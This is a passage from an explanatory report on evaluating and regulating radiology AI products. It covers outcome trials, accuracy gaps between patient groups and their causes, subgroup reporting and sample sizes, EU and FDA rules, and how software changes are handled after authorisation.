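Confirming a 12% reduction in interval cancers, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, would take about 590,000 women in each group, or nearly 1.2 million in total. Qin and colleagues estimate that a heart disease trial in people with the least plaque would also be impractically large.

Cost is another objection. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, calls randomised trials the best evidence but warns that their expense and length could shut out small developers. The company may also be selling a different version by the time a long trial ends, as happened with Transpara.

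Some products do not need an outcome trial. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that accuracy may be enough when software takes a measurement that radiologists already take by hand. If doctors know how to act on the volume of a nodule, and the software measures it as well as they do, a trial would mostly raise the price. This argument fails when the measurement is new or leads to new treatment. Software that measures plaque in people without symptoms could put many of them on medication for decades, and showing that it measures plaque as well as an expert would not show that they benefit.

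Requiring a trial for every product would be a mistake, but so is letting companies sell almost any class II product without one, as they can now. The case for a trial is strongest when software replaces a human reading, greatly increases the number of people who get a diagnosis, or leads to treatment that patients would not otherwise have had. Existing risk classes do not single out these products well. *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, from an EU research project, calls for more randomised trials of high-risk devices, but a rule limited to the EU's class III would miss nearly all diagnostic imaging software.

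A trial can also be informative without measuring deaths. LungIMPACT measured time to diagnosis, which was enough to cast serious doubt on prioritisation, since moving an X-ray up the queue is unlikely to improve survival if patients are not diagnosed any sooner. The trial was fairly simple to run. The hospitals randomised days instead of patients, took results from routine records and let patients opt out, which only one did.

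Health services could ask for this kind of trial before funding a product's widespread use, even where the law does not require one before sale. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use, has declined to recommend any AI product for chest X-rays because the evidence was insufficient. Manufacturers may still sell these products in England, but they have a commercial reason to find out whether patients benefit.

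## Why does accuracy differ between groups of patients?

Software that scores well on average can still miss more disease in women than in men, or raise more false alarms at one hospital than at another. The causes can lie in the training data, the images, the threshold for raising an alarm or the test used to measure accuracy. Researchers have studied these causes mostly in models they built from public collections of chest X-rays, because they can retrain and inspect those models, which they can rarely do with a marketed product.

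### The 2021 chest X-ray study

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on 707,626 chest X-rays from three American collections. These came from hospitals in Boston and Stanford and the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The networks learned to recognise a list of diseases and to give the label "no finding" when none of them was present. The researchers applied the same threshold to all patients and measured how often a network labelled someone who was ill "no finding", which they called the underdiagnosis rate.

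In the Boston data, the only set that recorded race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates at Stanford, but in the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The figure for the over-80s came from only 37 X-rays, and the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying.

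The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, where the network reported disease in a healthy patient. If the networks had simply been worse at reading these patients' X-rays, both kinds of error should have increased. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks were more likely to label these patients healthy, and suspected that they had learned this from data in which doctors had under-diagnosed them. Later studies have confirmed the pattern of errors but questioned this explanation.

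### Too few examples, different disease and wrong labels

Training adjusts a network to reduce its total error, so a group that supplies 2% of the scans has little influence on the result. *BenchX* (2026) tested research models that look for tumours on CT scans, and many found none of the tumours in Black patients. One model, MedNeXt, had the best results of all in Asian patients but found no tumours in Black or Pacific Islander patients. The paper names under-representation in the training data as a possible cause, along with differences in body build and imaging practice.

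These results may also reflect a very small test. Another model found every tumour in Pacific Islander patients, but its other score for that group implies that only a quarter of its alarms were correct. One tumour and three false alarms would produce exactly those figures. Group size alone does not explain the 2021 results either, since the smallest groups in that study did not consistently have the worst results.

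Disease can also look different from one group to another. Dense breast tissue appears white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and younger women more often have dense breasts. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* found that three AI systems all performed significantly better in women over 70 than in women aged 40 to 49. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show mathematically that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when groups differ in this way. Training on more scans of young women might narrow the gap, but it would not make tumours easier to see on the X-ray.

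Wrong labels can also make a network less accurate for one group. If doctors have overlooked a disease more often in that group, some of its diseased scans are labelled healthy in the training set, and the network learns to repeat the mistake. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) simulated this by training networks to classify breast density on mammograms, with wrong labels deliberately introduced for images from one manufacturer's machines. The network recognised 89.8% of the positive cases in the affected group when the tuning data had correct labels, but only 51.8% when the tuning data contained the same errors. A developer who cannot afford to relabel a whole training set may therefore gain a lot by checking the labels in the much smaller tuning set.

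### Shortcuts and the recognition of race

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with disease in the training data but does not cause it. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that predicted pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray, a cue that is useless at a new hospital. Some COVID-19 models had the same flaw.

A network could also use race as a shortcut if it can detect race in an image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms.

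The team then tried to find out which cue the networks used to predict race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build combined gave about 0.65. The networks still did well when the researchers removed the brightest pixels, which show bone, and in most cases they needed only one ninth of the image. Blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, still above chance. Because the signal seems to be spread across the whole image, developers cannot simply remove it.

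Other researchers suspect that much of the signal is not biological. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes it largely to cues such as how staff took the X-ray. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that AI could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from heart ultrasound. Its limited success with race seemed to come from characteristics that correlate with race.

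To test whether disease-detection models actually use race, Gichoya and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze it and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, object that success in this test does not prove that the network uses race to detect disease. The same features can serve two tasks if each task weights them differently, much as a person's height and weight help to predict both shoe size and blood pressure.

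A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether detection gets worse. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on six foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data.

| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the model's features | Average loss in AUC for findings after removing it |
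|---|---:|---:|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex and race strongly but hardly relied on them. They relied much more on heart failure, which is medically related to several of the findings. However, the method removes only information that a linear formula can extract, and a more flexible program could still recover race from what remained. The result is good evidence that these models do not rely heavily on race as a shortcut, but it does not rule out a small reliance, or a larger one in a network trained from start to finish on a single disease.

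### Scanners and protocols

Machines from different manufacturers produce images with different contrast, noise and sharpness, and reconstruction software can alter the images further. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared results on 22,673 screening examinations from Siemens, Philips and GE machines. Screening found cancer in only 115 of the women examined, so the sensitivity estimate for any one machine is imprecise. A broader review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that specificity fell by up to 24% when researchers tested models at outside hospitals, while sensitivity mostly stayed above 85%.

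A network's accuracy can differ between patient groups when hospitals image the groups differently. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed, with the beam entering from the front, while patients who can stand usually face away from the X-ray tube. If one group has more bedside X-rays, a network that is less accurate on these images will do worse for that group, even if a patient's race or sex doesn't affect its result for any given image.

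Other divisions between patients may matter more than sex, age and race. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to search for groups of similar images and found larger gaps in accuracy between them than between the usual demographic groups. A search for gaps tends to turn up large ones, so developers should confirm any such group on new scans before acting on it.

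### One threshold for everyone

Two groups can have the same AUC and very different error rates. In the invented example below, the software's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and every score in group B is half a point higher. The software raises an alarm at scores above 1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score of healthy patients | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score of diseased patients | 2 | 2.5 |
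| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 31% |

The software separates sick patients from healthy ones equally well in both groups, but it misses more disease in group A and gives more false alarms in group B. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw this pattern in 2021.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found that this explanation fits race differences in many models. The team tested 117 chest X-ray models on the Boston and Stanford data. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant race gap in AUC, but the false-alarm rate differed significantly by race in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the median model gave 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in the group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest. At Stanford, it gave 6 more.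 The team also trained 22 image-processing networks, some on racially balanced data, and found the same pattern.

The test could have missed moderate differences, since in Boston an AUC gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant. The results for age also differed from those for race. Within hospitals, AUC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, so a new threshold would not be enough to make those models equally accurate for young and old patients.

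The 2021 pattern persists in newer kinds of model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a model trained on both images and text. The model's rate of wrongly reporting "no finding" differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already objected to separate thresholds because the software would need to know each patient's group, small groups give unreliable thresholds, and racial categories have unclear boundaries. A threshold for each type of X-ray view avoids most of these problems, because the hospital already records the view. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, an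 earlier study by Lotter narrowed a racial gap in missed disease this way.

Accuracy also depends on which patients are used to set the threshold. In *Simulating mismatch*, researchers set the threshold on women aged 40 to 49 and then applied it to screening participants of all ages. The three systems detected 19% to 36% more cancers, but their false-positive rates rose by 130% to 232%.

### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

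Developers can also try to correct a model during training by giving more weight to under-represented groups, or by penalising the network for features that reveal which group a patient belongs to. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested such methods by training 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays. The models covered four labels, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, with many variations in settings.

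The corrections worked at the original hospital. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some corrected models closed this gap with about the same overall AUC. But models with smaller gaps between groups sometimes gave less reliable probabilities, so a score of 30% might mean a different actual risk in each group.

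The team then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. The models with the best overall accuracy in Boston were usually among the best elsewhere, but equality between groups did not carry over as well. In five of the 16 combinations of label and patient characteristic studied, the models with the smallest gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had only a weak positive relationship.

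One model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between men and women there, but it did worse on the Boston X-rays, especially for women. The rate at which it called sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues also found that models whose features revealed more about patients' demographics had larger gaps, and that those revealing the least had the smallest gaps at new hospitals. This correlation across models does not prove that demographic information causes the gap, because both could come from something else, such as heavy reliance on how staff took the image. The result could therefore be consistent with the finding that removing race barely affects detection, even though the two seem to conflict.

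Simple changes to the images may slightly narrow the gap in accuracy between racial groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. At an outside hospital, the AUC for predicting race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for disease hardly changed (0.742 to 0.738). The average racial gap in the AUC for disease fell from 0.078 to 0.068. At the original hospital, however, cropping reduced neither the recognition of race nor the gap.

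For a buyer, the 2024 study means that equal accuracy across patient groups at the manufacturer's test sites is weak evidence of equal accuracy at a new hospital.

### What tests of products have found

Results from research models do not apply directly to marketed products, which have different training data and thresholds. The largest published tests comparing accuracy between patient groups are in breast screening, though some of the systems tested may not be on sale.

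*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* used 306,839 mammograms from three UK regions to test AI as the second of two readers. A human reader paired with AI did at least as well as two human readers, within the study's margins, in every age, breast density and ethnic group. On its own, the software flagged 41.2% of interval cancers. The figure ranged from 33.3% to 46.8% across groups and was highest in dense breasts. Human readers may overlook more tumours that are visible on mammograms of dense breasts, which would leave more for the software to find, so the higher figure does not mean that dense breasts are easier for the software to read.

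The study of Google's mammography software in the National Health Service found no notable differences between the software and the first human reader by age, deprivation, ethnicity or breast density. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* acknowledges that the results for two small groups were inconclusive. Among women of mixed ethnicity, the software's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference.

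*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* found no notable differences between groups among 45,602 women. Sensitivity on Siemens machines was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than without it, but that group had only 35 cancers, so the difference amounts to two women. A much smaller study of one screening product, *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography*, found no significant difference between dense and non-dense breasts but had too few patients to detect one reliably.

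The three large UK studies test whether AI does worse than human readers within each group, not whether it is equally accurate across groups. If the software and the radiologist both miss more cancers in one group, the comparison will show no difference between them. A finding of no difference means that replacing a human reader with AI should not make existing inequality worse, but it is less useful for judging whether the software serves all women equally well.

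Evidence on chest X-ray and CT products is much more scattered. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) found in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* that only 24 of 79 published studies of chest X-ray products and 21 of 215 studies of CT products gave results by sex, age or ethnicity. They consider the literature too incomplete to combine into an estimate of bias, so it would be wrong to assume either that these products share the gaps of the 2021 models or that they are free of them.

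### When a gap is not bias in the software

A measured gap in accuracy between groups can come from the mix of patients in the test. Suppose software finds 95% of large collections of fluid around the lung and 60% of small ones, regardless of which group the patient belongs to. The two groups below each contain 100 patients with fluid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Large collections | 80 | 40 |
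| Small collections | 20 | 60 |
| Found by the software | 88 | 74 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 74% |

The entire 14-percentage-point gap comes from differences in the size of the collections. A study can detect this by comparing patients whose collections are similar in size, or by reweighting the results as if both groups had the same mix of sizes.

Glocker and colleagues did something similar with the Stanford X-rays, resampling the test set so that racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease. Before resampling, the model wrongly reported "no finding" in 23% of Black patients' images and 20% of white patients'. Afterwards, the rate was 20% for both. But for fluid around the lung, sensitivity was 71% for Black patients and 77% for white patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% afterwards. Case mix as they measured it could explain the first gap but not the second.

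Pooling data from different hospitals can also create a gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled their X-rays from all hospitals, the median racial gap was 21 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, far more than within either hospital. One model falsely reported a collapsed lung in 34 of 100 X-rays of Asian patients and 11 of 100 of Hispanic patients. All the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so this was partly a comparison of two hospitals. When the team compared patients of similar age with the same type of X-ray at the same hospital, most models still had a significant racial gap in false alarms, which suggests that these factors do not explain all of it.

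Chance also produces gaps, because measured accuracy will differ somewhat between the best and worst of several groups even if the software is equally accurate for all of them. In the Boston data, the median racial gap in AUC was 0.060, but chance alone would have produced about 0.046. Kim and colleagues' chest X-ray study reported an average gap of 0.069 at the same hospital, so part of it may also be due to chance.

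Errors in the reference standard are harder to correct. If doctors have overlooked a disease more often in one group, software that finds it will appear to raise more false alarms there, while software that repeats the doctors' omissions will look perfect. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, make this objection to the 2021 study, which drew its training and test labels from the same records. A program had extracted those labels from radiologists' reports, which adds more errors. Reweighting cannot fix errors in the labels, so researchers need a reference standard that does not depend on the original diagnosis, such as new readings by experts who do not know the patient's group, or a follow-up CT scan for everyone.

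Even with sound labels, researchers have to decide which differences to adjust for. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that every measure of bias depends on assumptions about what caused the differences in the data, and on an ethical judgement about which of those causes are acceptable. In the example of fluid around the lung, the adjusted figures correctly show that the software reads both groups equally well. But the software still misses 26 of 100 patients in group B, compared with 12 in group A, and a hospital that sees only the adjusted figures would not know this.

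## How can accuracy be checked for each group of patients?

A manufacturer can check its software's accuracy for each group of patients by splitting its test results, for example into women and men, and calculating sensitivity and specificity separately. American and European rules call for some analysis of this kind, but none sets a minimum number of patients per group or a maximum gap in accuracy between groups. Most published studies of marketed products give no results by group.

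### What the rules demand

In the United States, the binding special controls for computer-aided reading require enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each. In its nonbinding 2025 draft guidance, the FDA explains that this is because good results in some groups can hide worse results in others, and software that performs poorly in one group may be unsafe for those patients. The manufacturer may then have to narrow the intended use.

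Under the draft, a company can reduce the evidence it needs by claiming less about its device. If it advertises its nodule detector as accurate in women, it must test enough women to support that claim statistically. Without such a claim, it only needs to test "reasonable numbers" of women. A company without demographic records should show how it has controlled the resulting risks.

The MDR requires clinical evidence for a device's intended purpose, and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation plan must specify the target patient groups. A notified body can therefore object if a company wants to sell a detector for all adults but tested it only on people under 60. But the MDR does not list groups for which every manufacturer must report results.

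The AI Act is more explicit. Article 10 requires the manufacturer to check its data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom hospitals will use the system. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

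These duties start in August 2028 for medical devices, unless the European Commission limits them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to do so.

A representative sample can include too few patients from a small group to measure the AI's accuracy for them. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, advised companies to validate AI in the intended population. If a group makes up 2% of that population, a representative test with 200 diseased cases will include only about four from the group. To measure accuracy for those patients, the company has to include more of them than a representative sample would.

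### What published studies report

Walston and colleagues examined 545 studies published from 2010 to November 2024, covering 252 commercial radiology AI products. Of these studies, 392 described their patients by sex, age or ethnicity, and 77 also gave the software's results for those groups.

| Characteristic | Gave numbers of patients | Gave results by group | Gave both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
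| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of these | 392 | 83 | 77 |

The figures for sex leave out 92 studies of organs such as the breast and prostate, where comparing the sexes would make little sense. Another 27 studies gave results by age without patient numbers. These results are hard to use because a reader cannot tell whether a sensitivity of 95%, for example, comes from 20 patients or 2,000. Of the 45 studies that described ethnicity, 12 acknowledged that most of their patients belonged to one group.

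The 77 studies with both kinds of information cover only 52 products. Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray program, had the most studies, at 34, and 16 of them gave results for at least one characteristic. Another 135 products had one study each.

Newer studies were not clearly more likely to give results by group. The odds rose by an estimated 4% per year, with a confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Manufacturer funding made no detectable difference either. The FDA's public summaries have improved more. Lin and colleagues found results by group for 49 of 254 devices cleared since 2021, compared with 11 of 437 earlier ones. Across both periods, 49 summaries gave results by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity.

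One person searched for and sorted the journal articles in the review, so the counts may contain errors. Manufacturers may also have given regulators analyses that they never published. Still, a hospital that wants to know how a product performs in its own patients will usually find no published answer.

### How much an average can hide

Even without results by group, the overall sensitivity can be used to calculate the lowest possible sensitivity in any one group of test patients. Suppose a test includes 100 diseased patients, 47 of them women, and the software misses 16 of the 100. Sensitivity for women is lowest if all 16 missed patients are women. The software would then have detected the disease in 31 of 47 women, or 66%.

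In general, let S be the overall sensitivity and x the group's share of the diseased cases. If the software finds every case outside the group, all its misses fall inside it, and the group's sensitivity is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x

The figures in this example come from Walston and colleagues. The 84% is the average of 64 published sensitivity figures for Lunit Insight CXR, and the 47% is the average share of women in its studies. They also considered a group making up 14% of patients, the typical share of Asian patients in studies that recorded ethnicity. Sensitivity for such a group could be zero once overall sensitivity falls to 86%, because all 14 misses per 100 cases could be in that group. The paper puts this point at 85%. White patients had a typical share of 64.8%, so an overall sensitivity of 84% means that sensitivity for them is at least 75%.

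The paper uses each group's share of all patients, which gives the right answer only if the disease is equally common in every group. If women were 47% of the patients but 35% of those with the disease, the minimum would be 54% instead of 66%.

The formula gives the worst possible result, which is unlikely. Sensitivity in women would be 66% only if the software found every case in men. The calculation is therefore not evidence that any product has such a gap, but it does show that sensitivity can be good on average and still be much lower in a small group.

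### How many patients a group needs

Publishing results by group solves this problem only if the groups are large enough. If software finds 13 of 15 diseased patients in a group, its measured sensitivity is 87%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 62% to 96%, so its true sensitivity could be poor or excellent.

For a rough estimate of sensitivity to within a margin d, the number of diseased cases needed is

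n = 1.96² × S(1 − S)/d²

With a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this comes to 139. Detecting a difference between two groups takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between sensitivities S₁ and S₂, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [S₁(1 − S₁) + S₂(1 − S₂)] / (S₁ − S₂)²

The table converts these numbers into patients, assuming that the researchers include everyone who comes for a scan.

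| Aim | Diseased cases per group | Patients per group if 10% have the disease | Patients per group if 0.5% have it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points | 140 | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| Detect a gap between 90% and 80% | 200 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Detect a gap between 90% and 85% | 680 | 6,800 | 136,000 |

Walston and colleagues applied the first of these aims to studies of tuberculosis software. One study in Lesotho and South Africa had 1,232 patients, about 10% of them with tuberculosis. They calculated that it needed 1,399 of each sex, or 2,798 in total. Of 21 tuberculosis data sets, 14 were too small to meet this standard for both sexes. In one of them, only 0.2% of 3,047 people had the disease, so it would have needed about 85,000 of each sex.

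Manufacturers can avoid such totals by adding diseased cases from hospital archives to the test, but it is then hard to find enough cases from small groups. If a group accounts for 14% of cases, a company would have to search through about 1,000 diseased patients to find 140 from that group. If the group accounts for 2%, the company would have to search through about 7,000.

A legal limit on the gap between groups would also require large tests. Suppose a regulator demanded proof that sensitivity in one group was no more than five percentage points below that in another. Even if the software found exactly 90% of cases in both groups, the company would need about 565 diseased cases per group for an 80% chance of passing, and a smaller test would lower that chance.

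### Overlapping groups and repeated comparisons

A patient belongs to several groups at once, so reporting results separately by sex and by age can miss a problem in a combination of the two. The results below are invented, with equal numbers of diseased patients in each of the four combinations of sex and age group.

| Sensitivity | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 65 | 95% | 65% | 80% |
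| 65 and over | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| All ages | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Results reported only by sex and by age separately would show no difference, even though the software misses a third of cases in older women and younger men. Real patterns are rarely this neat, but the 2021 chest X-ray study often found that disease was missed most in patients who belonged to two badly served groups.

Checking every combination of patient characteristics is seldom feasible. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. With 140 diseased cases in each, the test would need 5,600 diseased cases. A statistical model can estimate results for small combinations by using data from larger ones, but it assumes that the combinations resemble each other, which may be wrong for the patients of most concern. It is more realistic for a company to choose a few combinations to test in advance, for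 medical reasons. For a breast-screening product, younger women with dense breasts would be an obvious choice.

The more groups a company compares, the more gaps it will find by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. The standard correction requires stronger evidence for each comparison, in this case a significance level of 0.25%. But this nearly doubles the number of cases needed to detect a gap of a given size.

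A strict correction is probably the wrong choice for a safety check. If a company finds a suspicious gap, it can test the software again on new scans from that group, but a real gap that the correction hides will affect patients. The correction makes more sense when a company wants to advertise that its product works especially well in one group, because it could otherwise test 20 groups and advertise whichever did best by chance.

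### Missing records and privacy law

Ethnicity is the hardest of the usual characteristics to check, because many data sets do not include it. Leaving out patients whose ethnicity was not recorded can also inflate the measured sensitivity, as leaving out rejected images can. For example, staff might not ask emergency patients about their ethnicity, and those patients' scans are harder to read.

Records can also be inconsistent. The FDA gives the example of a hospital that records sex at birth while the manufacturer's data use self-reported sex.

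Walston and colleagues think it is impractical to demand more rigorous data collection, because patients may decline to give this information. They recommend that researchers state clearly what is unknown and run a second test on a benchmark set with complete records. The second test is a good idea, but they are too pessimistic about collecting the data. Two of the large British breast-screening studies reported results by ethnicity, so health services can gather this information on a large scale.

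In the EU, data protection law is a further obstacle because it treats ethnicity, like health, as a special category of personal data that organisations may use only on specific legal grounds. Sex and age are not in this category. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special category data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to the hospitals that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. The EU intended manufacturers to be able to use this permission to prepare before the high-risk duties begin.

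The permission applies only where using the data is strictly necessary. The manufacturer or hospital must meet all of these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes
- only authorised people have access, and someone documents that access
- no other party receives or can access the data
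- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- its records explain why it needed the data

According to the National Law Review, EU data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that the wider permission apply only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, and the final wording largely reflects that request.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the amendment creates no obligation to look for bias. This is true for hospitals, but manufacturers of high-risk devices will still have to look for bias under Article 10, a duty the amendment left in place.

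The ban on sharing is the most awkward condition. A hospital that holds ethnicity records apparently cannot use Article 4a to send them to the manufacturer, which usually has none. The hospital could instead run the software itself and return only totals, such as "25 of 28 cases found". Totals that identify nobody are not personal data, although very small groups might still need protection.

### Ways to get better evidence

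Regulators, manufacturers and hospitals could improve the evidence in several ways, which differ mainly in who pays.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Larger shared test sets | Collecting scans, confirming diagnoses and replacing old cases | Companies may tune products to the test |
| Minimum quotas | More test cases for every manufacturer | Small groups may be impossible to fill |
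| Pooled studies | Little beyond publishing counts | Studies differ in versions, thresholds and patients |
| Local testing by hospitals | Staff time and expert readings at each hospital | Most hospitals have too few cases |
| Narrower labelling | Lost sales | Under-tested patients lose access |

An independent laboratory could build a shared test set from many hospitals' scans, include extra patients from small groups, and run every product on the same scans. Buyers could then compare products directly. Walston and colleagues suggest public-private partnerships or a network of such laboratories. The laboratory would have to keep the scans secret and replace them regularly so that companies couldn't tune their products to the test. In Europe, it would also need a legal basis other than Article 4a, such as patients' consent, to gather ethnicity data from several hospitals.

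Quotas for each patient group would be easy to enforce, but a regulator should count diseased cases rather than patients. Otherwise a company could fill its quota for women with healthy women and learn nothing about how often its software misses disease in them. A quota of 140 diseased cases would be reasonable for each sex and broad age band when the disease is common. For a small ethnic group or a rare disease, the same quota could keep a useful product off the market or lead the manufacturer to exclude those patients from the product's intended use.

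Pooling allows researchers to use studies that are too small on their own. If the AI detected 13 of 15 diseased patients from a group in each of ten studies, the combined result would be 130 of 150, and the interval would narrow from 62%–96% to about 80%–91%. The tuberculosis data sets that were too small individually could therefore contribute to a pooled estimate. Researchers should compare groups within each study before combining the results, because differences between hospitals can otherwise look like differences between patient groups.

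Local testing has the advantage of using the hospital's own scanners and patients. But if a hospital has 200 diseased cases and 14% are from one ethnic group, it has only 28 cases from that group. If the software finds 25 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 73% to 96%. A sample this small could reveal a very large accuracy problem but not a moderate one. Small hospitals could combine their totals. Local testing would also be wasteful if hundreds of hospitals ran tests that the manufacturer could have run once.

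A narrower label works well for characteristics such as age or scanner type. RevealAI-Lung, for example, is for adults only. Restricting a product by ethnicity would be much harder to defend, because hospitals would have to sort patients by ethnic group before reading their scans, and patients whom researchers had already neglected would also lose any benefit of the software.

Manufacturers could instead keep the broad intended use and state the evidence for each group on the label. A radiologist learns more from "found 13 of 15 Asian patients with the disease" than from "87%", because the count shows how few patients the figure is based on. Manufacturers that have analysed their tests by group already have these counts. Walston and colleagues support a standard format similar to a nutrition label.

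Regulators should start by requiring these counts, because they cost little and make pooling possible. They could then set quotas for sex and age for common diseases. Small ethnic groups will probably need shared test sets, since no single manufacturer or hospital is likely to have enough cases.

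## What happens when the software changes after authorisation?

Scanners, patients and diseases change over time, so a program that never changes can become less accurate (González, Fuchs and colleagues, *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, 2024). Retraining it on recent scans is the obvious remedy, but the retrained program may make different mistakes.

### How a better average can hide a loss

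In this invented example, a company retrains a cancer detector mostly on scans from maker A's machines.

| Scanner maker | Cancers in the test | Found by the old version | Found by the new version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 900 | 765 (85%) | 810 (90%) |
| B | 100 | 85 (85%) | 65 (65%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 875 (87.5%) |

Training reduces the network's total error, so it can improve results on the many scans from maker A's machines while worsening them on the few from maker B's. The company can truthfully advertise higher overall sensitivity, but a hospital that has only maker B's scanners now misses 35 cancers in 100 instead of 15. Results can worsen in the same way for a small group of patients.

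Partly because of this risk, most products do not learn from the scans they process in hospitals. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI that changes, notes that marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation. The manufacturer can still release a new version, but the software stays the same between releases. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* mentions that a program that kept learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed, and locking prevents this too.

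### When a change needs a new 510(k)

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. The manufacturer makes this judgement first. If it decides a change is minor, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a menu, it records the change in its quality system instead of applying to the FDA. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and generally covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

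A company will often need a new 510(k) if it retrains a detector to find more nodules or adapts it to another maker's scanners. A company that retrains every year could therefore have to submit a new application every year.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids this, much as Japan's IDATEN system does. The company describes the changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

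The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 4 December 2024. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, a law firm's summary, found the draft and final versions largely consistent.

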